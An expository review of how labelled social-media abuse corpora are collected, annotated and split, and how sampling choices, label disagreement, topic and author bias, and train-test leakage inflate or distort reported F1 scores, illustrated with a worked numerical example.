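# Annotation quality and label imbalance in social-media abuse datasets, and their effect on reported scores

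## How labelled posts become a score

Abuse detection is the automatic identification of posts that insult, threaten or demean people. Most abuse detection systems learn from posts that people have labelled, and researchers then test the systems on other posts labelled the same way. A labelled abuse corpus is a collection of some thousands of tweets, comments or forum posts, each with a label such as "hateful" or "not hateful". A published score measures how well a system's labels match the human ones.

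The earliest corpus in *Tackling Online Abuse*, a survey by Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2019), dates from 1997 and held 1,222 private messages collected from the webmasters of controversial websites. Of these, 7.5% counted as "flames", meaning insulting or abusive. Many more corpora have appeared since, and *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) gathers 135 of them in 36 languages, just over half with posts from Twitter. Research groups publish most of these, but companies supply some of the largest, in which the label is the platform's decision to keep or remove a comment. The most common stated purpose is to support automation or model development (39 corpora), followed by opening up new research directions or neglected languages (34). Others fill a particular gap. *An Expert Annotated Dataset for the Detection of Online Misogyny* (Guest, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021)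 uses Reddit because many misogynistic communities gather there and earlier work on misogyny had relied mainly on Twitter.

### What the labels mean

Annotators look for different things in different corpora, and the terms for them overlap confusingly. Mishra and colleagues use "abuse" for any expression that aims to denigrate or offend a person or a group, such as a gender or ethnicity. The abuse may be explicit (a slur or a threat) or implicit (sarcasm or a stereotype presented as a joke).

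Offensive language, the widest of the usual categories, covers rude, impolite and often profane speech. In *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, Yin and Zubiaga (2021) add intention on the speaker's part to define abusive language, and place hate speech within both categories. Hate speech attacks people because of an identity such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the boundary with the sentence "They should lock you up!", which is threatening but becomes hate speech only when the speaker adds a slur against the target's group.

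Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, built a widely used corpus to separate hate speech from offensive language. They asked crowd workers to sort about 25,000 tweets into hate speech, merely offensive language, and neither. Their definition of hate speech covers expressions of hatred towards a group and language intended to derogate, humiliate or insult its members, but not swear words in quoted rap lyrics or banter. The workers tended to treat racist and homophobic slurs as hateful and sexist ones as only offensive, so much of what another corpus would call sexist abuse is labelled offensive here. Some papers add a further term, such as "toxic", which *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reserves for vulgar or profane texts, whether or not they abuse anyone.

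Sexism and misogyny are harder to separate. Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, define sexist content as implicit or explicit abuse directed at women because of their gender, alone or in combination with another identity. They use "misogyny" more narrowly, for expressions of hate. Deligianni, Horne and Doumas (2026), in *Using psychological theory to ground guidelines for the annotation of misogynistic language*, treat the two words as interchangeable, because "sexism" covers both in the psychological theories they draw on. *Divided by discipline?*, a systematic review by Dutta, Banducci and Camargo (2024), found both usages and no consensus across disciplines.

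Differences between labelling conventions can reverse a post's label. EXIST, a yearly competition in detecting sexism, labels tweets "sexist" whether they express, describe or criticise sexism (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of EXIST 2025*). A woman's account of a stranger putting his hand on her leg in the subway therefore counts as sexist. Guest and colleagues, however, label replies that challenge misogyny as non-misogynistic. A system that has learned one convention well will lose marks under the other.

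Of the 135 corpora that Wang and colleagues examined, 23 give no definition, 71 use a borrowed one and 41 have their own. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared the definitions of six well-known English corpora and concluded that most of the public datasets are incompatible because they define equivalent concepts differently. Labels can also be inconsistent within a single corpus. In a large set of Wikipedia comments, they found 317 labelled obscene but not toxic, although obscenity was supposed to be a subtype of toxicity.

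Khurana and colleagues argue that a definition's scope should depend on its purpose. A platform that wants a pleasant environment needs a broad definition, while a tool for law enforcement needs a narrow one that covers only punishable speech. That seems right, so a universal definition would probably not solve the problem, and a score is always relative to the definition used. The arithmetic is the same in every case, so "abusive" here means whichever label a dataset is built to find, which statisticians call the positive class.

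### From collected posts to a published score

The sexism corpus of Kirk and colleagues illustrates every step from labelled posts to a score, because they built it for a shared task. In a shared task, organisers release labelled posts for training, withhold the labels of a separate test set, and rank the competing teams on one official score. This one, Explainable Detection of Online Sexism (EDOS), was part of SemEval 2023, a long-running series of such competitions in language processing.

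The organisers started from 34 million posts on Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and 42 million comments from Reddit forums where they expected sexism. They drew a pool of a million entries from each site and picked 10,000 from each pool, using keywords and the scores of existing classifiers to find entries likely to be sexist. Without this selection, the labellers would have read mostly harmless text, since the organisers cite estimates that abuse may make up as little as 0.1% to 1% of what people post. In the finished corpus, 24% of the entries are sexist.

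Nineteen trained annotators then labelled the entries, with three reading each one. All were women and had passed a 200-entry screening test. If the three agreed on whether an entry was sexist, their answer became the reference label, which is used to judge whether a system is right. If they disagreed, an expert chose the label. Other corpora more often use a vote, and Wang and colleagues count 48 that use a simple majority.

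The organisers then split the 20,000 entries into three parts. A system learns from the training set (14,000 entries), its makers compare versions of it on the development set (2,000), and the test set (4,000) is held back until the end. Holding posts back helps prevent a system from scoring well merely by memorising its examples. As Yin and Zubiaga point out, this method assumes that the training posts, the test posts and all future posts come from the same distribution. Their review finds that hate speech datasets regularly violate this assumption, and that scores drop sharply when researchers run a system on a different corpus.

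In January 2023 the teams received the test entries without labels and sent back a prediction for each. They could submit twice at most, with the second attempt allowed in case of an upload mistake. Around 90% of the systems used transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and most teams had trained theirs further on the labelled entries. Scoring works the same way for systems that don't learn from the corpus. For example, Deligianni and colleagues put written annotation guidelines into the prompts of large language models and had the models label posts directly.

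EDOS scored teams by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the sexist and non-sexist classes. In the final ranking of 84 teams for the yes-or-no task, the winner scored 0.8746 and the median team scored 0.8322.

More recent competitions follow the same format on a larger scale. According to EXIST 2026's *Why EXIST?*, the organisers released the meme test set on 9 April 2026 and accepted submissions until 14 May, and 122 teams submitted 1,306 sets of predictions for memes and short videos. EXIST also accepts predictions of the share of annotators who chose each label. Most published scores still compare one predicted label per post with one reference label, as the following example explains.

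### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, and later sections reuse them. A test set contains 1,000 posts. Three annotators vote on whether each post is abusive, and the majority vote becomes the reference label.

| Votes for "abusive" | Posts | Reference label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 850 | not abusive |
| 1 of 3 | 70 | not abusive |
| 2 of 3 | 40 | abusive |
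| 3 of 3 | 40 | abusive |

Eighty posts are abusive, so the prevalence of abuse (its share of the set) is 8%. The annotators disagreed about 110 posts, of which 70 got one vote for abuse and 40 got two. Half of the posts labelled abusive therefore got that label by a two-to-one vote. Real data can show even less agreement. In the corpus of Davidson and colleagues, a majority of coders called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but only 1.3% were called hate speech unanimously.

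Now a system labels the same 1,000 posts. It flags 96 of them as abusive. Of these, 48 really are abusive according to the reference labels and 48 are not. A confusion matrix sets out every combination of reference label and prediction:

| | System flags the post | System passes the post | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label: abusive | 48 (true positives) | 32 (false negatives) | 80 |
| Reference label: not abusive | 48 (false positives) | 872 (true negatives) | 920 |
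| Total | 96 | 904 | 1,000 |

All the usual scores come from these four cells.

Accuracy is the share of posts that the system labels correctly, which here is (48 + 872) / 1,000 = 0.92. A system that never flags anything would also get 920 posts right, so it would have the same accuracy.

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are abusive, 48 / 96 = 0.50, so half of the system's flags are false alarms. Recall is the share of abusive posts that the system flags, 48 / 80 = 0.60, which leaves 32 abusive posts undetected. Raising one usually lowers the other, since a system that flags more readily tends to catch more abuse but also to raise more false alarms.

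F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / (0.50 + 0.60) = 0.545

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a system can't get a high F1 on this dataset by flagging every post. Flagging all 1,000 posts gives perfect recall and a precision of 0.08. The ordinary average of those two numbers is 0.54, about the same as the real system's score, but the F1 is only 0.15. F1 can also be calculated from counts, as twice the true positives divided by that same number plus both kinds of error. For the real system, this is 2 × 48 / (2 × 48 + 48 + 32). The formula leaves out the 872 harmless posts that the system correctly passed. Because this F1 covers only the abusive class, it is called positive-class F1.

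Published classifiers show gaps like the one between the constructed system's accuracy of 0.92 and its F1 of 0.545. Davidson and colleagues report an overall F1 of 0.90 for their best classifier, but its precision on the hate speech class was 0.44 and its recall 0.61. That gives an F1 of about 0.51, slightly below the constructed system's. The overall figure is much higher because three quarters of the tweets were offensive but not hate speech. Guest and colleagues report both an accuracy of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.43 for misogyny in their abstract. Their classifier's accuracy is slightly higher than the constructed system's, but its F1 is clearly lower.

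Label errors and the rarity of abuse both affect a score like 0.545. F1 is calculated as if all 80 reference labels were correct, including the 40 that one annotator in three rejected. In EDOS, the ten best systems all got the same 162 test entries wrong. Kirk and colleagues reread 100 of these and judged that the systems were right and the reference label wrong in 24 of them. These entries were unusually difficult, so the error rate in the whole test set is likely lower. F1 also rises when abuse is more common. If 240 of the 1,000 posts were abusive, roughly the share in EDOS, a system that caught the same proportion of abusive posts and wrongly flagged the same proportion of harmless ones would earn a higher F1 without being any better at detecting abuse.

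## Choosing which posts to label

The people who build a corpus largely decide how much abuse it contains. Abuse is rare in ordinary traffic. *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) puts it at between 0.1% and 3% of tweets, depending on the label. Annotators working from a random sample therefore have to read many posts to find a few abusive ones.

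The number of posts to read is the number of abusive posts wanted, divided by the prevalence. For a rough price, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, paid about $5,000 to have three crowd workers label each of 9,667 tweets, or 52 cents a tweet. At that rate, finding 500 abusive posts costs:

| Prevalence | Posts to read | Judgements, at three per post | Cost |
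|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6,250 | 18,750 | $3,200 |
| 1% | 50,000 | 150,000 | $26,000 |
| 0.3% | 167,000 | 500,000 | $86,000 |

If a dataset has only 500 abusive posts and a fifth of them go into the test set, each one that a system misses lowers its recall by one percentage point. So dataset builders collect posts from places where they expect to find abuse. When Yin and Zubiaga reviewed the field in 2021, every social media corpus of hateful or offensive posts they knew of had used some form of this targeted sampling.

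### Keywords and hashtags

For years, researchers used the corpus from Waseem and Hovy's *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016) more than any other. Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter by hand for common slurs, noted which terms recurred in hateful tweets, and settled on 17 queries. Some were slurs, and others were subjects that attracted abuse, such as "immigrant", "gamergate" and "MKR", the hashtag of the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, whose female contestants drew many sexist tweets. The searches also turned up a few prolific users. Over two months they retrieved 136,052 tweets and labelled 16,914 of them, finding 3,383 sexist and 1,972 racist, a prevalence of 32%. This is about ten times the highest estimate of Founta and colleagues. Waseem and Hovy left the classes unbalanced to keep the data realistic, but their queries had already raised the share of abuse.

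Davidson and colleagues started from Hatebase, a list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. They searched Twitter for the listed terms, downloaded the timelines of the 33,458 users they found (85.4 million tweets), and drew 25,000 tweets at random from those containing a listed term. The positive class makes up 5% of the sample if it includes only hate speech, and about 80% if it also includes offensive tweets. The list was loose enough to include "bird" and "charlie", and Davidson and colleagues recommend a shorter one with higher precision.

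A shorter list would make labelling cheaper but would worsen the other problem with keywords, which is that the corpus excludes hate phrased in any other way. Rahman and colleagues measure this with "relative coverage", the number of hateful posts without a known hate word as a percentage of the hateful posts that have one. Their own corpus, collected without keywords, scores 14.6%. They report 0% for both Davidson and colleagues' corpus and Waseem and Hovy's. The figure for Waseem and Hovy can't be right, since several of the 17 queries are not hate words, and in a separate count, described below, only 44% of that corpus's abusive tweets contained a word from a lexicon of abusive words.

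Systems do worse on the posts that keyword lists miss. Rahman and colleagues trained a classifier built on BERT, an early transformer, on part of their corpus and tested it on the rest. Its F1 on the hateful class was 0.48 for posts containing a hate word and 0.27 for posts without one. The second score is imprecise because it is based on only 15 hateful posts, of which the classifier found four. But two other models also did worse on posts without a hate word, as one would expect of systems that rely on the words themselves.

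### Communities and known users

Guest and colleagues selected posts by forum instead of by keyword, because searching for slurs mostly finds explicit abuse. They took 12 Reddit forums that earlier research had identified as misogynistic, and added 22 that the moderators of those forums recommended. Some of the additions were not misogynistic, such as a support group for former members of one of the 12. For 11 weeks they collected the complete threads under each forum's 20 most popular posts. They then added one thread from each of 71 randomly chosen forums, and these threads supplied 16% of the entries.

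Even so, only 8.1% of the entries were misogynistic. (The paper also gives 10.6%, but that is a share of labels, and one entry can have several.) Whole threads contain a lot of ordinary conversation, which makes this corpus more realistic than most, but it overrepresents the habits of a few communities. After "bitch", the most common misogynistic terms were "stacy" and "stacies", incel forum slang for attractive, unattainable women that would rarely appear elsewhere.

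Collecting posts from accounts known for abuse raises the share of abusive posts much further. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 African languages. For Twi, native speakers gathered tweets by hand, using keywords and the accounts of public figures who often post abuse, and 95% of the corpus is hateful or abusive. For Somali, where the team relied on keywords, the figure is 38%. Keywords alone failed for Hausa, partly because a word like *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. For Hausa and several other languages, the team had annotators pick out likely abuse before the main labelling. That first judgement then counted as one of four votes on each post, which probably tilted the final labels towards abuse.

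### Boosted random samples

Boosted sampling mixes a random sample with a smaller set of posts likely to be abusive. Founta and colleagues collected 32 million tweets over eleven days in 2017 from Twitter's public stream, which carried about 1% of all traffic. They removed spam, retweets without new content and tweets in other languages. For the boosted part, they kept tweets that contained at least one offensive word and that a sentiment tool scored as strongly negative (below −0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1). The final 80,000 tweets were 87.5% random and 12.5% boosted.

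This is the mildest of the common methods, though the boosted part still favours angry posts with swear words over polite contempt. Rahman and colleagues put the resulting prevalence at 5%, counting only hateful tweets. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, give 14.1%, counting every kind of abuse in a smaller version of the corpus.

### Pre-screening by a model

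A classifier trained on older corpora can also pick the posts. For EDOS, Kirk and colleagues combined this with keywords. The 10,000 entries from each site consisted of:

- 1,000 with a sexist keyword
- 1,000 with a sexist keyword and a topical one such as "she" or "girl"
- 1,000 spread evenly over the range of toxicity scores from Perspective, a public scoring tool
- 1,000 spread evenly over the scores of a sexism classifier that they had trained on seven older corpora
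- 1,000 on which those two scores differed by at least 0.8
- 5,000 that combined topical keywords with other Perspective scores, such as the one for identity attacks

In the resulting EDOS dataset, 24% of posts were labelled sexist. Mixing selection methods avoids depending on any single one, but posts on which two classifiers disagree sharply are presumably harder to classify than ordinary ones. In this respect, an EDOS score may understate how well a system would do on everyday posts.

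Rahman and colleagues used no keywords. They trained five kinds of model on each of five older corpora, ran all of them over a large random collection of tweets, and pooled every tweet that any model scored above a threshold. They then labelled a random sample from the pool, because labelling only the top-scoring tweets had produced less variety. They found that 14% of the sampled tweets were hateful. The method misses any kind of abuse that none of the models learned to recognise from the older corpora.

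Active learning reduces that dependence. The builders label a few posts, train a model on them, label the posts it rates most likely to be hateful, and retrain. In a simulation on their finished corpus, Rahman and colleagues found about 80% of the hateful tweets after labelling half of the corpus. But the simulation could only choose from tweets already in the pool, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on raw traffic.

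### The builder sets the prevalence

These percentages don't measure how common abuse is on a platform, which would require a random sample of the platform's posts, but they do affect scores. The hypothetical system in the worked example above catches 60% of abusive posts and wrongly flags 5.2% of harmless ones. The last column of the table gives the positive-class F1 it would get at each corpus's prevalence if those two rates stayed the same.

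| Corpus | How the builders chose posts | Positive class | Prevalence | F1 of the same system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | List of hate words | Hate speech | 5% | 0.46 |
| Guest and colleagues | Forums, plus some random ones | Misogynistic | 8% | 0.55 |
| Founta and colleagues | Random, with a boosted part | Any abuse | 14% | 0.62 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Pool picked by models | Hateful | 14% | 0.62 |
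| Kirk and colleagues | Keywords and model scores | Sexist | 24% | 0.68 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 17 queries | Sexist or racist | 32% | 0.70 |
| Muhammad and colleagues, Somali | Keywords | Hateful or abusive | 38% | 0.71 |
| Muhammad and colleagues, Twi | Keywords and known accounts | Hateful or abusive | 95% | 0.75 |

Real systems would not keep the same error rates across such different posts, so the column shows only one effect. That effect is still large enough that F1 scores from different corpora cannot be compared without adjustment.

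### Topic bias: the football problem

How posts are selected also affects which words are associated with abuse. To examine this, Wiegand and colleagues trained the same simple text classifier separately on six corpora in 2019. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides a corpus into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. Macro F1 was generally higher on corpora where more of the abuse was explicit. It was 0.88 on a corpus of Wikipedia comments, where 77% of the abusive posts contained a word from a lexicon of abusive terms, and 0.70 on a Facebook corpus, where 33% did. Waseem and Hovy's corpus was an exception, with a score of 0.805 even though only 44% of its abusive tweets contained such a word.

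A classifier could score well on Waseem and Hovy's corpus by detecting football, because many of its sexist tweets were about women commenting on sport. Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in each corpus by how strongly they were associated with the abusive label. In the corpus of Founta and colleagues the top ten were all insults and swear words, but in Waseem and Hovy's the list began with "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer".

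Wiegand and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they ran the trained classifier on 500 new, random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive. Second, they deleted 25 topic words unrelated to abuse from the corpus and repeated the cross-validation. Macro F1 fell from 0.805 to 0.747, compared with 0.763 when they deleted the 17 query terms instead. They had looked for topic words only among the 100 words most associated with abuse, so the true effect is probably larger.

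Another corpus contained a lot of antisemitic material, and almost 80% of its 256 mentions of the word "Jew" were in abusive posts. A classifier trained on it would therefore tend to treat the word itself as abuse.

Wiegand and colleagues recommend testing a classifier on a different corpus from the one it was trained on. Their classifier scored between 0.53 and 0.62 on the other five corpora when trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. It scored about 0.85 when trained on the Wikipedia comments and tested on Founta and colleagues' tweets, and about the same when the two were swapped. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the football test because the corpora also differ in source and labelling rules.

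### Author bias and leaks between training and test

A further weakness of Waseem and Hovy's corpus is that a few users wrote most of its hateful tweets. Waseem and Hovy had partly reported this, stating that nine users sent all the racist tweets. Also in 2019, Arango, Pérez and Poblete, in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, recovered 14,949 of the tweets and found that two users had written 65% of the hateful ones. One had written 44% of the sexist tweets and the other 96% of the racist ones. They calculated that a program that only recognised these two accounts would get an F1 of 0.87.

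They then reran two published systems with reported F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.94 on this corpus. Both results depended on information from the test posts leaking into training.

One system learned word embeddings from all the labelled tweets, including those it was later tested on. When Arango and colleagues used only the training tweets for this step, its macro F1 fell from 0.931 to 0.731.

The other system used oversampling, which copies posts of the rare class so that a model sees more of them. Its makers tripled the hateful tweets before dividing the data, so copies of the same tweet ended up in both the training and test sets. When Arango and colleagues divided the data first and copied only within the training set, macro F1 fell from 0.945 to 0.796. They put the chance of a given hateful tweet landing in both parts of a 15/85 split at 38%, but this understates the leak, because about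 98% of the hateful tweets in the test set have a copy in the training set. A test tweet lacks one only if both of its other copies also fell in the test set, which has a probability of 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%. A program that only looked up exact matches would therefore be almost perfect.

Fixing the leaks did not stop the same users from appearing in both the training and test data. When Arango and colleagues split the corpus again so that no user appeared in both, macro F1 dropped to 0.44 for one system and 0.35 for the other. In this test the systems had to learn to detect racism almost entirely from one person's tweets, so the low scores reflect the corpus as much as the systems.

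To fix this, they capped each user at 250 tweets per class and added the hateful tweets from Davidson and colleagues. They trained both systems on this mixture and tested them on the 9,000 tweets of a 2019 shared task on hate against women and immigrants. F1 on the hateful class rose from 0.21 to 0.53 for one system and from 0.22 to 0.62 for the other, with half as many training tweets as before. But F1 on the harmless class fell from 0.74 to 0.50 and from 0.73 to 0.46, so macro F1 rose by only four and seven points. The share of hateful tweets in training had grown from 32% to 42%, and both systems flagged far more tweets of both classes as hateful. The evidence that a few prolific users inflate a score is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this fix works.

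### What later builders changed

Guest and colleagues cite Wiegand and colleagues as a reason for adding the 71 random forums. Kirk and colleagues used six selection methods because a single one is more prone to bias, and dropped forums with fewer than 100,000 comments so that niche vocabulary would not dominate. In the corpus of Rahman and colleagues, only seven of the 9,534 authors contributed more than two tweets. Muhammad and colleagues still needed keywords in 2025, however, because Twitter's search interface supported only two of their 15 languages.

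Large language models that label posts from written instructions, without training on the corpus, can't learn to associate abuse with its football players or its two prolific users. Their scores still depend on the share of abusive posts in the test set and on which kinds of abuse the dataset builders' search found.

### Splitting the corpus

These findings lead to a fairly short procedure. The order matters, because a later step can't repair a mistake in an earlier one.

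1. **Remove duplicates before splitting.** This includes retweets and copied text. Founta and colleagues filtered out retweets, yet Rahman and colleagues still removed about 8,000 duplicates from the 100,000 tweets in the public file.
2. **Put all of an author's posts on the same side, and cap how many each author contributes.** Where author names are missing, whole threads or forums can serve instead. A split that only keeps the share of abuse equal in both parts, like the one Guest and colleagues used, does nothing to keep a thread together.
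3. **Take the test posts from a later period than the training posts.** A two-month collection may catch one season of a cooking show, and a random split puts that season in both parts.
4. **Oversample, select features and tune on the training part only.**
5. **Never rebalance the test set.** If the makers of the constructed system threw out harmless test posts until half the set was abusive, its F1 would rise from 0.545 to about 0.73.
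6. **Publish the sampling method beside the prevalence.** "24% sexist" means little without "chosen by keywords and classifier scores from Gab and 24 Reddit forums". Ideally each post also carries a tag for the method that selected it, so that others can score the random part separately.

Separating authors between training and test data can conflict with privacy. The organisers of the 2019 shared task refused to give Arango and colleagues any user information, citing European data protection law and arguing that detection should be about language, not users. Kirk and colleagues stored no user data, so nobody can check whether a few people wrote much of the sexism in EDOS. Dataset builders who have user identities could make the split themselves and release only the split and the share of abusive posts that the most prolific authors wrote.

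Topic bias is easier for an outsider to check, because the check requires only the posts and their labels. Listing the words most associated with the abusive class, as Wiegand and colleagues did, takes a few minutes. If the top words are mostly sports terms, names or hashtags, a high score on that corpus probably depends partly on those words.

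## Recruiting, instructing and checking annotators

After choosing the posts for a corpus, its builders decide who will label them, what to tell the annotators and how to check their work. Each decision changes which posts end up in the abusive class.

### Who does the labelling

Crowd workers are the cheapest annotators. Sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) offer small paid tasks to thousands of people, so a research group can have several of them label each post. Other groups train a few students, or recruit people who know the subject, such as gender scholars, activists or professional moderators. Some recruit members of the group that the abuse targets.

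Zeerak Waseem compared crowd workers with feminist and anti-racist activists in 2016. The crowd workers labelled more tweets as hate speech than the activists did, and classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better. The classifiers may have performed better only because the activists were more consistent, since consistent labels are easier to learn. Zeinert, Inie and Derczynski (2021), in *Annotating Online Misogyny*, conclude from the same comparison that amateurs can label a post about as well as an expert when several of them agree.

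Experts disagree too. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) cites a kappa of only 0.46 for comments judged by two professional moderators. (Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.) In Waseem and Hovy's corpus, 85% of the disagreements between annotators were about sexism, although the annotators knew the subject well.

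Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured how much annotators' beliefs affect their labels. They had 641 American MTurk workers rate the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swear words. The workers then filled in questionnaires about seven attitudes, their politics and their identity.

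Beliefs predicted the ratings better than identity did. Workers who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, so the scale accounts for about a third of the variation between workers. Racism ratings also correlated with the belief that hate speech does harm (0.53) and with conservative politics (−0.44). Women rated the posts as more racist than men did, by about a third of a standard deviation. Black and white workers did not differ significantly in their racism ratings, and differed only slightly in their offensiveness ratings (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5). The pattern reversed for posts in African American English, which conservative workers rated as more toxic.

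In a second study, closer to how researchers normally build a corpus, 173 workers labelled 571 posts. Two Black workers, two white conservatives and two white liberals labelled each post. Beliefs about racism, free speech and the harm of hate speech were still detectably linked to ratings of the anti-Black posts, but the link looked weaker, perhaps partly because Sap and colleagues had cut each attitude scale to a single question.

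Even modest differences between annotators matter when only three of them read each post. In the constructed test set from the worked example, three annotators produced 80 abusive posts out of 1,000. If each was the odd one out equally often, any two of them disagree about 73 posts, and the third decides the label on those. Hiring a third annotator who called all 73 abusive would have increased the abusive class to about 127 posts, and hiring one who called none of them abusive would have reduced it to about 53. No real recruit would be so uniform, but these limits show that one hiring decision could put the prevalence anywhere between 5% and 13%.

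Recruiting annotators from the targeted group does not remove the disagreement. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied slurs that some Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women have reclaimed for use among themselves. They recruited 21 people through groups such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, and each person labelled 100 texts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed. Agreement was close to chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha (which uses the same scale as kappa) of 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Agreement should be higher on other tasks, because here every text contained a slur, the texts often gave no clue about who wrote them, and the annotators had no training. But the result shows that an all-female team, like the one behind EDOS, cannot count on its members to agree just because they are all women.

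### Prescriptive and descriptive guidelines

The instructions annotators receive matter at least as much as who the annotators are. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) divide annotation guidelines into two kinds in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Descriptive guidelines invite annotators to give their own opinion, while prescriptive guidelines set out one definition and tell annotators to apply it whether or not they agree with it.

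The argument for descriptive guidelines is that people hold different opinions about what is hateful, and a corpus can record these as a survey would. A platform could then estimate how many of its users would accept a given decision. But a survey needs many respondents. Sap and colleagues could use 641 readers per post because they had only 15 posts. With only three readers per post, a corpus cannot represent any particular population, and its users cannot tell a minority opinion from a mistake.

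Prescriptive guidelines suit anyone who needs a system to behave in one specified way, such as a company with a content policy. When annotators disagree under such guidelines, either somebody misread them or they are unclear, and the dataset builders can fix either problem. Outsiders can also read the definition and object to it. But good guidelines are hard to write, annotators need time to learn them, and no document covers every post. Somebody also has to choose whose view of hate speech the guidelines adopt.

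Whether builders ask annotators for opinions or give them a definition to apply changes what a majority vote means. In the worked example, 40 posts received the abusive label by two votes to one. If the builders had asked for opinions, one annotator in three did not find these posts abusive, and a single label hides that disagreement. If they had supplied a definition, one annotator in three probably applied it wrongly, and the majority label is a reasonable correction. Röttger and colleagues argue that the builders of most corpora do neither properly, because they leave room for opinion without planning for it and then discard it by majority vote.

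They tested the difference by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 tweets from the corpus of Davidson and colleagues as hateful or not.

| Group | Instructions | Pairs of labels that match | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Whether the post meets the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
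| Control | Same question as the prescriptive group, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group had the prescriptive question and a definition, yet its members agreed with one another no more than people who were giving their own opinions, and they disagreed about much the same posts. So the detailed guidelines produced the agreement, not the wording of the question. Similarly, in an earlier experiment that Sang and Stanton describe, annotators who saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct reached an alpha of only 0.29. The annotators of many published corpora received little more than a definition, so their labels are probably closer to opinions than the corpus builders intended.

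High agreement does not make a guideline right, because annotators who consistently apply a bad rule will agree on bad labels.

Some dataset builders want something between prescriptive and descriptive annotation. For *Misogyny classification of German newspaper forum comments* (2022), eight annotators, seven of them experts, aimed to reproduce the everyday judgement of the newspaper's moderators. This goal is prescriptive, but the rule exists mainly in the moderators' habits. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) makes rules easier to trace by having annotators record which guideline each label rests on. When two people disagree, the builders can then see whether the annotators applied different rules or read the same rule differently.

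### From codebook to final label

Guest and colleagues trained their annotators because earlier research had found that untrained crowd workers struggle to recognise misogyny. They first drew up a taxonomy from the academic literature and adjusted it on small samples of posts. At the first of its three levels, an annotator decides whether an entry is misogynistic. At the second, a misogynistic entry gets one or more of four categories: pejoratives, such as slurs; treatment, meaning threats or talk of controlling and manipulating women; derogation, such as claims that women are stupid or immoral; and gendered personal attacks. Other entries can count as counter-speech, personal attacks without misogyny, or neither. The third level adds details such as the kind of derogation.

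Six annotators then learned a codebook that explained these categories, and the team updated it in response to their feedback. The annotators read each thread in order, because some entries make no sense alone. In one, the writer mocks "the hamster" in someone's tiny brain, and only the earlier comments show that this is about women. For every category except "none", the annotators also highlighted the words that justified the label.

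Two people labelled 43% of the entries and three people labelled the rest. If their answers matched exactly, including the highlighted words, the label stood. All other entries went to a weekly meeting, where a PhD researcher who had developed the taxonomy led the discussion of each one until the annotators agreed.

Before these meetings, kappa for the yes-or-no question was 0.48. Kappa was highest for pejoratives (0.56), which an annotator can often recognise from a single word, and lowest for misogynistic personal attacks (0.15). Annotators originally applied 188 counter-speech labels, 39% of which came from one person, and only 10 remained after the meetings. The number of these labels also fell over the first few weeks, as annotators learned to tell a comment that is merely pro-women from one that answers misogyny.

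Guest and colleagues' kappa of 0.48 measures agreement on the raw labels, before the facilitated meetings that produced the final ones. Nobody knows how closely a second team with another facilitator would have matched the final labels, and a facilitator who wrote the taxonomy probably has more influence in a discussion than the annotators do. Guest and colleagues published all 15,816 original labels with the 6,567 final ones, so others can check what the meetings changed.

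### How other teams did it

Zeinert and colleagues hired full-time annotators, with benefits, to label Bajer, a corpus of 27,900 Danish posts and comments. They looked for variety in age, gender, dialect and profession. Each annotator began with about 150 posts, which the group then discussed. After that, two or three people labelled every post, and the team discussed disagreements in weekly meetings. Once the team had labelled 7,000 posts, the annotators worked alone, with a 15% overlap between pairs to check agreement. Agreement, measured as label overlap, rose to about 0.7 and dipped near the end, when the material changed to longer Reddit posts. Kappa for misogyny was 0.54.

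Annotators who disagreed could first revise their own labels, which settled about three quarters of the cases. Many disagreements were presumably slips or misreadings, but some annotators may simply have given way to a colleague. The team wrote rules for the harder cases. For example, a quotation without comment counts as not abusive, because the user's reason for posting it is unclear.

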